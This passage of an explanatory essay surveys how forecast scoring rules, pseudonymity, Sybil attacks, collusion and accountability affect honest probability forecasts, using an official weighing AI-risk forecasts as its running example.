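A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win, but honesty is guaranteed only if entrants treat the questions as unrelated. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, cite a result that the number of questions required grows faster than the number of entrants, whereas an ordinary contest among honest entrants needs only a few more questions each time the number of entrants doubles. They know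 of no significant competition that has used such a lottery.

Their own proposal, WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), has no lottery. It compares each forecast with a better estimate of the probability than the outcome alone. To score one entrant, the organiser finds the other entrants who did best against the outcomes, averages their forecasts on each question, and measures how far the entrant was from that average. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A good forecaster who said 6% would get a very poor Brier score of 0.88, but a WOMAC score of 0.0004 if the best of the others averaged 4%.

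Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on the 1,683 people who answered all fifty questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest and on 304 participants in a US government-funded tournament. They scored everyone both ways on random sets of questions and checked which score better predicted Brier scores on ten other questions. WOMAC did better on both data sets. That would help the official, who could learn more from a short record.

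It is less certain whether WOMAC makes people honest. The supporting theorem covers an ideal contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities, and it assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Old data also can't show how people would behave under the new rule. The rule penalises anyone who is right when the best forecasters are wrong, because it measures distance from those forecasters and gives no direct credit for predicting the outcome.

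### Stakes outside the score

A forecaster may also care what other people do with the forecast. A company selling protection against cyberattacks would rather the official believed the risk was 30% than 4%, and a government contract is worth much more to the company than a few places on a leaderboard.

Let *S* be what one full Brier point is worth to the forecaster, in money or standing. Moving a report away from their belief by a distance *d* costs them *Sd*² on average. If the move brings an outside benefit of *B*, lying pays whenever

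*B* > *Sd*².

If a Brier point is worth $1,000, for example, a shift of 10 percentage points has an expected cost of only $10.

Any outside interest, however small, gives a forecaster a reason to misreport, though a smaller interest produces a smaller distortion. If the benefit grows steadily with the size of the shift, *d*, at a rate of *b*, the forecaster's net gain is *bd* − *Sd*², which is largest when *d* = *b*/(2*S*). With a Brier point still worth $1,000, the most profitable shift is 10 percentage points when the benefit is $2 per point, and one point when it is 20 cents per point.

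The benefit of distorting a forecast also depends on how much weight the official gives it. If the forecast has weight *w* in the official's average, moving it by *d* moves the average by *wd*, so doubling the weight doubles the most profitable distortion. Giving extra weight to accounts with good records therefore makes those accounts better targets for a bribe. A good record on questions where the forecaster had nothing at stake is weak evidence that they will be honest when they do have a stake.

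### Forecasting to look skilled

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that these problems affect even forecasters who want only a reputation for accuracy.

In their model, everyone shares some public information, and each forecaster also has private evidence of uncertain quality. Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2%, a forecaster's own research points to 6%, and the two sources are equally reliable. The honest forecast is then 4%, from which an audience that expects honesty can infer that the research pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, which would make the research look two points off. If they publish 3% instead, the audience will infer that the research pointed to 4%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. Moving towards the consensus therefore makes the forecaster look better informed.

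Audiences can anticipate this shading, but that doesn't make forecasters honest. A forecaster can then credibly convey which side of the consensus their evidence falls on, but not how far from it, even to a reader who fully understands the forecaster's incentives. On AI risk, a well-known expert might say the danger is "higher than people think", and readers might never learn whether the expert privately believes it is 10% or 40%.

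A prize for the most accurate forecaster has the opposite effect. It encourages forecasters to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because someone who is right far from the consensus shares the prize with fewer people. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) combines the two motives in one model. With the same numbers as above and a very large field competing for one prize, its formula gives a forecast of about 4.5% instead of the honest 4%. A reader who knew the incentives could convert 4.5% back to 4%, so exaggeration does less lasting damage than vagueness. When forecasters have both motives, the distortions cancel out at exactly one balance between the two. At any other balance, forecasts are distorted in one direction or the other.

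The theory doesn't settle which direction to expect. If forecasters know how good their evidence is, they can show confidence by making bold forecasts, so even the reputational motive can lead them to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues found exaggeration in magazine forecasts of US economic growth. In a European Central Bank working paper on currency forecasts, Allayioti and Garratt found mixed evidence that leaned toward exaggeration.

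A laboratory test supports part of the reputational model. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2023), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had some participants report on an uncertain state of the world while others judged how well informed the reporters were. Reporters were more truthful when the state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, because there was less of a consensus to conform to. They were also more truthful when the evaluators assumed they always told the truth.

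All of these distortions arise only when an audience can connect forecasts to a source. The panel run by Saeri and colleagues published only group results, so its members had little to gain by distorting their answers. A pseudonymous account with a valued track record does have such an audience, even if nobody knows who owns it.

### When nobody can collect

The Brier proof still holds when payment is delayed. Lehmann notes that a proper rule stays proper when a forecast has only a small chance of being scored, and the same is true when the payment comes late and is worth less. But a smaller payment means a smaller *S*, so outside stakes have more influence. At 5% interest, $100 payable in a century is worth about 76 cents today. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also points out that the winner will be dead by then.

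Extinction does break the proof, because only overestimates can ever be penalised. The first part of the expected score drops out and leaves

(1 − *p*)*q*².

The best report is *q* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann gives an everyday example in which a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promises to reward accuracy at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay the reward, so the employee does best by saying zero.

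Lesser catastrophes fall in between. Suppose a payment received after the event would be worth only a fraction *c* of its normal value to the forecaster, because markets have collapsed or money has stopped mattering. The best report is then

*cp*/(*cp* + 1 − *p*).

A forecaster who believes in a 10% risk should report about 9% if *c* is 0.9, but only about 1% if *c* is 0.1. For the official's question, *c* is at the high end of this range, since banks and forecasting websites would probably survive a $100 billion cyberattack. The distortion becomes serious for the disasters that worry AI safety researchers most.

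This makes the best-known numbers on extinction hard to interpret. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. An archived copy of Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* shows 1,285 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%. Any of them who cared only about points should have entered the lowest number the site allows, though many were surely trying to be honest for other reasons.

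In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes trading tickets to shelters that might survive a disaster. A ticket becomes more valuable as the disaster looks more likely, and its owner can sell it while there are still buyers. But its price would also depend on how good the shelter is. The forum post *futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that irrationality is a bigger obstacle than collecting the winnings, because people judge such risks so badly, and markets do so little to correct them, that prices would be unreliable even if bets paid out.

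### Scoring forecasters against one another

If the outcome will never be known, an organiser can score forecasters against each other's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups and rewards each group for predicting the other's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that forecasters who expect the other group to aim for accuracy will do best by aiming for it themselves. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for questions that ordinary tournaments can't score.

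The method's weak point is that any shared answer can be self-fulfilling. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if they all agree. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always works carefully, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, only the careful answer is stable. The method therefore requires participants to know something about one another's habits, though not which of them is careful.

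To test it, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online to forecast ten questions that would resolve within weeks, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's, and a control group that the winners would be drawn at random. Errors were scaled so that the control group's standard deviation was one, with lower scores being better. Median error was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes and −0.52 for the group scored against the panel, a statistically indistinguishable difference, compared with −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the group scored against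 the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51.

This shows that people will work to match a panel they respect, but Lehmann objects that it isn't quite the proposed method. The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who they had good reason to think were closer to the truth. Two groups of equals predicting each other might behave differently, and experienced forecasters might be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody could check them against the truth, and two teams with the same blind spots would also agree.

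Peer scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. In an image-labelling game that Lehmann describes, players earn points when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of scoring by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely, so that a useful fact is likely to reach both teams. That won't help with the unnamed insider at the AI company. The insider's forecast is interesting only because it may reflect evidence that outsiders lack, and reciprocal scoring would reward the insider for leaving that evidence out.

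There is less evidence for related methods. "Peer prediction" pays people according to how their answers relate to the answers of others with similar evidence. When a team led by Gao tested a simple version with online workers in 2014, the workers soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and a group paid a flat rate answered more truthfully. Lehmann cautions that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that telling the truth in it took no effort. Another method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. In most tests of it, researchers simply told participants that honesty would maximise their reward. That message made answers more accurate, but it would have worked just as well without the scoring method behind it. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse to recommend any of these methods for practical use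 yet.

Colluding accounts are a worse problem under reciprocal scoring than under the Brier score. The thirty new accounts that say 30% can't make a cyberattack happen, so their scores would eventually suffer under outcome scoring if they are wrong. But suppose they join a reciprocal contest with two teams of twelve honest forecasters each. If the organiser divides them evenly, each team has fifteen controlled accounts out of 27, which is a majority, so both medians are 30%. All thirty accounts get perfect scores, and an honest forecaster who says 5% is marked down as wrong.

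### What a real name would repair

Publishing forecasters' legal names would not reduce the incentive to exaggerate that winner-take-all prizes create, and might increase it if entrants mainly want fame. It would also tend to worsen reputational distortion, because more of a person's career would then depend on how each forecast looks.

A public name helps most when a forecaster has outside stakes. An official who learns that a forecaster sells security software can tell which way the forecast is likely to be biased and discount for it. A name also lets employers, clients and regulators punish a forecaster caught shading a forecast. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and the leaders of AI companies have enormous stakes even when they forecast under their own names. A trusted third party could give the official most of the same information by checking a pseudonymous forecaster's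 interests and publishing them.

A legal name is harder to abandon than a pseudonym, which helps when a question takes decades to resolve. Someone can still ask a professor in 2050 about a forecast from 2026, but the owner of a pseudonymous account may have dropped it long before then. This matters only to forecasters who expect to be alive and to care, and it makes no difference to a forecast of extinction.

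Identity checks would help most in peer scoring, where they could stop one person from filling both teams. The organiser could check identities privately and publish only pseudonyms. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend keeping team membership secret so that friends on opposite teams can't find each other and agree on a number. Friends could still do this by telling each other which team they are on, and identity checks wouldn't prevent it.

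## Fake and disposable identities in theory

Scores reward and penalise accounts, but one person can own several accounts and abandon any of them. If new accounts are free, a forecaster can escape a bad record by opening a new account, or submit thirty forecasts that seem to come from thirty people. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out how much damage this can do, and some of their remedies don't require anyone to publish a legal name.

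### What free names cost newcomers

Computer scientists use the term whitewashing for dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation is possible when people can do this.

In their model, players meet in random pairs every round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. A public record lists everything done under each name. Every round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the players. Anyone can take a new name for free, so nobody can tell a real newcomer from a returning cheat.

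When names are permanent, a simple convention sustains cooperation: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the convention last round, and cheat anyone who broke it. The convention fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect the extra payoff of 1, and return as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. Threatening to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence doesn't solve the problem, because in a large population somebody will cheat by mistake or for fun in almost every round, and cooperation will collapse.

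Friedman and Resnick call the convention that survives "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with veterans, and veterans cheat them part of the time. Newcomers have to fare just badly enough that starting again costs as much as cheating gains. If a tenth of the players leave each round, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. The average payoff per round is then

1 − *α*/(2 − *α*),

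or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a fifth of the players leave each round, it falls to 0.89.

No equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) does significantly better if the population is large and mistakes are rare but never absent. The proof first shows that veterans must expect to do enough better than newcomers that starting over under a new identity isn't worthwhile. It then shows that the least wasteful way to create that gap is to take from newcomers and give to veterans. This also penalizes honest newcomers, because any exemption for them would cover returning cheats too.

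Forecasting differs from this game because a bad score may reflect poor judgment or bad luck instead of cheating. But giving new accounts a low weight still imposes dues on them, and whitewashing is a reason to set that weight lower than in the shrinkage calculation, which gave an account with no record the weight of an average member of its group. Suppose 100 real newcomers join a site each year with an average error variance of 0.03, and 100 people with an error variance of 0.06 drop their bad records and return under new names. The average new account then has an error variance of 0.045, so it should get only two thirds of the weight that a real newcomer deserves. A security engineer who joined this week with excellent information about cyberattacks would lose influence because of the people who came back, and the official would underuse that information.

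The theorem also assumes that players can't foresee when they will leave. Someone who plans to abandon a well-regarded account can use it for one last misleading forecast, and the dues they paid years ago won't deter them.

Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, reached a similar result with a different method, modelling how successful strategies spread through a population. When people use reputation to decide whether to help one another, those who reward good behaviour can outcompete whitewashers only if they help strangers less than half the time, and even that may not be enough.

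### Charging for a name

A site could instead charge for each account, so that restarting costs money and newcomers don't have to be penalized in other ways. But the same fee is a heavier burden for some people than for others. Friedman and Resnick consider a population where poor players value money a hundred times as much as rich players do. If a tenth of players leave each round, a lifetime of full cooperation is worth 10 to any player. With their payoffs, the fee must exceed about 110 to stop a rich player from cheating and restarting, but no poor player would pay more than 10 to join.

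Forecasting sites would face a severe version of this problem. A $50 fee would drive away students and hobbyists, some of whom forecast very well, but would hardly deter a company hoping to influence a government contract. A refundable deposit would be easier on honest users, but somebody would have to decide who had misbehaved and who had simply forecast wrongly.

### One person posing as many

Sybil attacks also threaten computer networks that protect data by storing copies on several machines, because this protection fails if all the machines belong to the same person. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a trusted authority to check identities, an attacker can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

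His argument covers the obvious substitutes for an authority. A site might ask each account to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, but someone with fifty times the computing power of the weakest honest user can pass as fifty users. If the site tests accounts one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to open any number of accounts. The site might instead admit anyone whom five existing members vouch for, but an attacker who gets five fake accounts admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

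An attacker on a forecasting site can use extra accounts to move the published forecast, manufacture a good track record, or collect more rewards.

### Moving the published forecast

Suppose a site publishes the median of *n* honest accounts, and an attacker adds *k* fakes that all post a higher number than any honest account. Half of the *n* + *k* forecasts lie below the new median. If *k* is smaller than *n*, all of those are honest, so the new median falls at the honest forecasts' quantile

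(*n* + *k*)/(2*n*).

Fifty fake accounts against 100 honest ones move the median forecast to the 75th percentile of the honest forecasts. Once the fakes outnumber the honest accounts, the attacker can choose the published number.

An average would be easier to move than a median. If the 100 honest accounts average 5% and the fifty fakes forecast 100%, the average rises to about 37%. The same fakes would move the median to the 75th percentile of the honest forecasts, which might be 8% if honest people mostly agree or 40% if they don't. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often that far apart, so a median protects them less than it would protect a forecast of next month's inflation. Many specialised questions attract few forecasters, which makes them easier to manipulate. The official's thirty new accounts could push the median only to the 65th percentile of 100 honest forecasts, but they could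 set the median to any value they chose on a question that only twenty honest people had answered.

New fake forecasts have more influence on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus's does. For such a median, *n* and *k* in the formula become the total weights of the honest and fake forecasts. If the average honest forecast has decayed to half weight, 25 new fakes can move the median as far as 50 could if all forecasts were weighted equally.

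Giving new accounts less weight limits the influence of fakes. If each fake counts for a tenth of an honest account, fifty of them move the median only to about the 53rd percentile. A patient attacker could get around this by having the fakes copy the crowd's forecast for a year, which would earn them respectable scores without any skill. The attacker could then move them all together on the question that matters. But the fakes would have almost identical histories, which the earlier correction for shared errors would catch.

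### Manufacturing a track record

An attacker can also open many accounts, planning to discard nearly all of them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so an attacker with 1,024 accounts can enter each set once, with every forecast at 0% or 100%. However the questions resolve, exactly one account will have a perfect record, and ten more will have only one mistake. The attacker then abandons the other accounts and advertises the one with the perfect record.

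A guesser has one chance in 1,024 of matching the winning account's record only if that account was chosen before the questions resolved. If the owner picked it afterwards, a reader who sees no other accounts may still apply those odds and mistakenly treat them as proof of skill.

Each additional question doubles the number of accounts needed for a perfect record, so twenty questions would take more than a million. But a good record that isn't perfect is much cheaper to fake. Suppose the owner of 1,000 accounts copies the crowd's forecasts and moves each one up or down at random by a distance *d*, on independent questions where the true probability is 50% and the crowd says so. These moves worsen the average account's Brier score by *d*². The luckiest of 1,000 accounts will typically finish about 3.24 standard deviations ahead of the average account, so after *n* questions its expected lead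 over the crowd is

3.24*d*/√*n* − *d*².

With the best choice of *d*, this comes to about 2.6/*n*. The best fake account would lead the crowd by about 0.05 Brier points after 50 questions, 0.026 after 100, and 0.011 after 237. With 1,000 accounts, a lead of 0.02, the figure used earlier for a skilled forecaster, is easy to fake over 50 questions and hard to fake over more than about 130. Faking is harder on questions with probabilities closer to 0 or 1, because luck can produce only a smaller lead.

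This gives the official another reason to prefer long records. She can also defeat the trick completely, without learning anyone's name, by choosing an account first and counting only questions that resolve afterwards. That takes time, so it won't help with a decision due this month unless somebody chose accounts and began tracking them earlier.

### Collecting extra rewards

Some payment schemes pay every account something, so a person can earn more by opening more accounts. If a site pays each account one dollar minus its Brier score, an account that always says 50% earns 75 cents per question. Thirty such accounts earn $22.50 per question and provide no information. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) points out that schemes in which nobody can lose money reward uninformed and even misinformed people and encourage fake accounts.

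Making the worse forecasters pay the better ones doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to open extra accounts. Under one such scheme, each account receives its own score minus the average score of the other accounts. Suppose someone scores 0.9 and their two rivals each score 0.5. That person earns 0.40 with one account, a total of 0.53 with two accounts that submit the same forecast, and 0.73 with ten. Extra accounts also increase the losses from a bad forecast, but anyone who expects to beat the average has a reason to open more.

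### A betting rule that makes splitting pointless

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, found a rule that removes this advantage. Each account submits a forecast and a wager. After the outcome is known, its profit is

*m*(*s* − *A*),

where *m* is its wager, *s* is its score (one minus the Brier score, for example), and *A* is the average score of all accounts, weighted by their wagers. Accounts that beat the average take money from accounts that fall short of it, and the organiser pays nothing.

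Suppose one person bets $30 on a forecast of 80%, another bets $70 on 40%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.64, and the weighted average is 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.736. The first person wins 30 × (0.96 − 0.736) = $6.72, and the second loses the same amount. If the first person had split the $30 equally among three accounts that all said 80%, the weighted average would still be 0.736. Each account would win $2.24, for the same total of $6.72. If the event doesn't happen, the first person loses $10.08 whether they use one account or three.

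Giving the accounts different forecasts leaves the owner worse off. With $15 on 70% and $15 on 90%, the first person would win $6.51 if the event happened and lose $10.29 if it didn't, which is 21 cents worse in either case.

The 2008 paper also proves a uniqueness theorem. Among betting rules whose payments vary smoothly with the forecasts, only weighted-score rules have all five of these properties:

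- The organiser pays out exactly what the players bet.
- Payments don't depend on who owns an account.
- Honesty is strictly the best strategy.
- If one player changes a forecast and expects to earn more as a result, no other player's expected payment rises.
- Splitting or merging accounts that make the same forecast changes nobody's total payment.

The score can come from any proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1, and the rule may depend on the total amount bet. So an organiser using a different kind of payment rule has to give up at least one of these properties.

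The theorem assumes that players care only about their average winnings, settle their wagers before choosing a forecast, and don't change their minds when they see other people's bets. It also implies that nobody can win more than they wagered, so the rule can't offer the large payouts that attract people to long shots. Losses are usually small too. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, say that this defeats the purpose of a wager. They propose a lottery in which one player wins the whole pot, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to their payout under the original rule.

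Small losses are a particular problem for questions about disasters, because someone who wanted to make a risk look ten times as large could do so for very little money. Suppose everyone else says 1% and one player bets $100 on 10%. If the disaster doesn't happen and that $100 is a small part of the pot, the player loses about 99 cents.

### A fair payment rule with an unfair average

A Sybil-proof payment rule prevents people from earning more by splitting their money among accounts. It doesn't make splitting costly, so someone can still use many accounts to sway a published forecast that counts every account equally.

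Suppose 100 honest people bet $10 each and all forecast 5%. An attacker uses thirty accounts to bet $1 each on a forecast of 30%. The payment rule treats those accounts as a single $30 bet, but a plain average counts them as thirty people and rises from 5% to 10.8%. The attacker loses about $2.55 if the event doesn't happen.

The organiser can close this gap by weighting the published forecast by money as well. In the market that Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022) designed in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, a buyer posts a forecasting task, sellers submit forecasts with wagers, and the operator combines the forecasts using the wagers as weights. In a wager-weighted average, thirty $1 accounts have no more influence than one $30 account. To reach 10.8%, the attacker would have to bet $300, and would lose about $20 if the event didn't happen.

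That is eight times the cost, but still trivial for anyone with a commercial interest in the official's decision. Wagers also measure confidence and wealth, which are weak proxies for accuracy. The market that Raja and colleagues propose does not use past performance, so a rich beginner would have more influence than a forecaster with little money and an excellent record.

### Forecasters who collude

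Separate people can also coordinate their forecasts, and under ordinary scoring rules they can earn more by doing so. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of three forecasters who think the chance of rain is 20%, 40% and 60%. A sponsor pays each of them one dollar minus their Brier score. If they report honestly, they earn a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If they all report their average, 40%, they earn $1.92 or $2.52, which is eight cents more whether or not it rains. They can share this riskless profit, which economists call arbitrage, so that all three are better off.

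The group's gain equals the sum of the squared distances between its members' beliefs and their average, so groups that disagree more gain more. A third party could organise the scheme by collecting private forecasts, submitting the average under every name, and keeping the gain.

In this example the average forecast is still 40%, so an official who looked only at the average would not be misled. But if she also looked at the individual forecasts, she would see three people agree completely and might become too confident. Their scores would also be identical from then on, so she could never learn which of them was the best forecaster.

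*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2012) shows that the problem also affects schemes in which forecasters compete for one another's money, including weighted-score betting. Group members who disagree can all gain by reporting a compromise. The claim by Lambert and colleagues (2008) that a group maximises its expected winnings only when every member is honest therefore holds only if the members share the same belief.

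Chen, Devanur and colleagues found in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that, under the same betting rule, a person with no knowledge can make a riskless profit by copying others. Suppose two people bet $10 each on forecasts of 10% and 70%. A third who bets $10 on the average, 40%, wins 60 cents whether or not the event happens. In a sealed contest, nobody knows the average in time to copy it, but many forecasting sites display it continuously. The researchers propose comparing each player with the others' average forecast instead of their average score. A copier then earns nothing, the organiser keeps the spare money, and versions of the rule remain Sybil-proof.

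Designing a payment rule that resists every coalition proved harder. Freeman and colleagues found one that works if nobody's forecast is too close to 0% or 100%. But with five forecasters limited to between 10% and 90%, it could require payments of more than ten trillion dollars. Scaling the payments down would leave some forecasters earning almost the same whatever they said. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021), Neyman and Roughgarden then proved that a rule can strictly reward honesty and rule out arbitrage without limiting forecasts.

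These rules remove only the profit that colluders can make from the scoring system, so they won't stop a group with an outside stake in the official's decision.

### Proving that each account is a different person

Most of the attacks in this section depend on the number of accounts one person can control. Proof-of-personhood schemes limit that number by checking that each account belongs to a different person, without publishing that person's identity.

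Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted organisation issues each person one pseudonym for a given community, and never issues a replacement. Other members can then treat newcomers well, because a newcomer with such a pseudonym can't be someone who cheated there under an earlier one. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from accidental mistakes, and nobody is excluded for lack of money.

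The organisation doesn't even need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the cryptographic method, called a blind signature, with an analogy. A forecaster writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her legal name. The organisation checks that she has never applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the organisation's signature onto the sheet inside. She can then use the sheet to prove that the organisation approved her pseudonym without seeing it. She should wait before using the pseudonym, or the organisation could guess from the timing which new account is hers.

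The hard part is checking that applicants are different people. Douceur's result implies that only a trusted authority can do this reliably, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that he offers no method. In practice, staff have to check people manually or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen credentials. An attacker can still borrow or rent other people's credentials. If students would rent theirs for $20 each, fifty votes would cost $1,000, which would deter a prankster but not a company with a large contract at stake.

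If the checks work, nobody can drop a bad record and start over, enter 1,024 sets of answers, or single-handedly outvote a hundred people. But the checks can't show that the forecasters are independent. Thirty employees of one security company would pass as thirty different people, yet they may all give the forecast their employer prefers. A credential also doesn't stop its owner from letting an AI system write the forecasts.

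The organisation must also decide how widely each pseudonym applies. If every forecasting site shared one system, forecasters could not escape a bad record by switching sites, and the official would have more resolved questions by which to judge each account. But the more someone writes under one name, the easier it is to work out who they are. An employee of an AI company who wanted to warn the public might accept a permanent pseudonym on one site, but stay silent if the pseudonym linked the warning to all their other forecasts.

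## Experiments on accountability and anonymity

In theory, a public name or a score can make forecasters more or less honest, depending on what they stand to gain. Researchers have studied the effects in practice by giving people the same task under different rules. Some of these experiments measure whether forecasters become more accurate. Others measure how much listeners trust a source, which may have little to do with its accuracy.

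### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on people who expected to answer for their judgments. Accountability reduced bias under some conditions, made no difference under others, and sometimes made bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people know about it before they reach a view, respect the audience, don't know what the audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

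These conditions matter because people who know their audience's opinion can adopt it, and people who have already taken a position can focus on defending it. People who can do neither have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own view before a critic does.

Professionals also adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. A well-known AI researcher who forecasts under their own name is in a similar position, because they know what their colleagues and employer think and may have published an earlier estimate they would rather not retract.

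Most experiments on accountability lasted a single session and used tasks whose answers the researchers already knew, so they are a poor match for forecasting AI risk. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, included harder tasks. Accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks that were politically charged or had highly random outcomes, and it sometimes made performance worse. Many questions about AI risk are both politically charged and very hard to predict.

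Laboratory studies have tended to favour process accountability over outcome accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite experiments in which people who had to explain their methods gave better-calibrated probabilities and searched for information more thoroughly. But they doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluators approved of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. A government analyst usually knows the approved method and can follow it without much thought. The experimenters also tended to interview people in the process condition about their reasoning, while some people in the outcome condition got only a cash bonus. The process groups may have done better partly because the researchers seemed to take them more seriously.

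### Process and outcome accountability in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer test in the 2014–15 season of the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. It randomly assigned volunteers to outcome accountability, process accountability or a mixture of the two, and gave them the same 90-minute training. Over ten months, the 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the end of 2014.

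People in the outcome group received Brier scores and a ranking. Those in the process group received a monthly score out of 100 that did not depend on whether their forecasts came true. Half of it came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as frequent updating, and half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of their written reasons. The raters did not see who had written the reasons or what probability the writer had given. The mixed group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

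The project averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, which gives yes-or-no forecasts double their score on the 0-to-1 version. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The gap between the outcome and process groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

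The difference between individual forecasters in the two groups was smaller still, at about 0.018, or roughly 0.009 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. That is less than half of the 0.02 lead used earlier to show how a track record earns extra weight, and another measure of error showed no significant difference. But while the two groups were about equally accurate on questions early in the season, the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The researchers think this happened because people judged on results were freer to experiment with their methods, while people judged on process stuck to the guidelines.

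Another group, with no accountability, scored 0.41, which was 0.49 standard deviations worse than the outcome group. This comparison is much weaker because the group's members had joined after reading press coverage of the tournament, used a separate website, and received neither training nor feedback. The researchers acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained people under outcome accountability scored 0.27. The lack of feedback might, because forecasters who never learn how they did have little chance to improve, whether or not anyone holds them accountable.

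The tournament also tested how written reasons affected readers. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing a comment from the process group, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount in both cases. Having to justify a forecast made people more persuasive without making their advice more useful, so the official shouldn't give a forecast much extra weight just because its written case is impressive.

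The official's pseudonymous account is scored and ranked, much as the outcome group was. The experiment did not test whether publishing legal names would have added anything. Its results apply best to AI questions that resolve within a year or two, such as how a model will score on a test. On a question about 2050, forecasters would get no results to learn from, and the outcome group's advantage seems to have come from learning from results.

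Outcome scores can also be unfair to people who warn of danger. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a sound prediction may look wrong because someone acted on it, citing the Y2K computer bug as a disputed example. If the official pays for extra protection because of the panel's 15%, and the protection prevents an attack, the panel will score worse than someone who said 1%. Tetlock and Mellers also describe analysts who defend an overestimate as the right mistake to make, arguing that missing a real threat would have done far more harm. That argument may justify buying protection against a 5% risk, but it doesn't justify calling the risk 20%.

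### Hiding names within a group

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method, which collects answers in private rounds and hides participants' names. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains that the person who talks most in a meeting has a great deal of influence, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Members also feel pressure to conform. Dalkey expected the private rounds to reduce both problems. The group's forecast is usually the median of the final answers.

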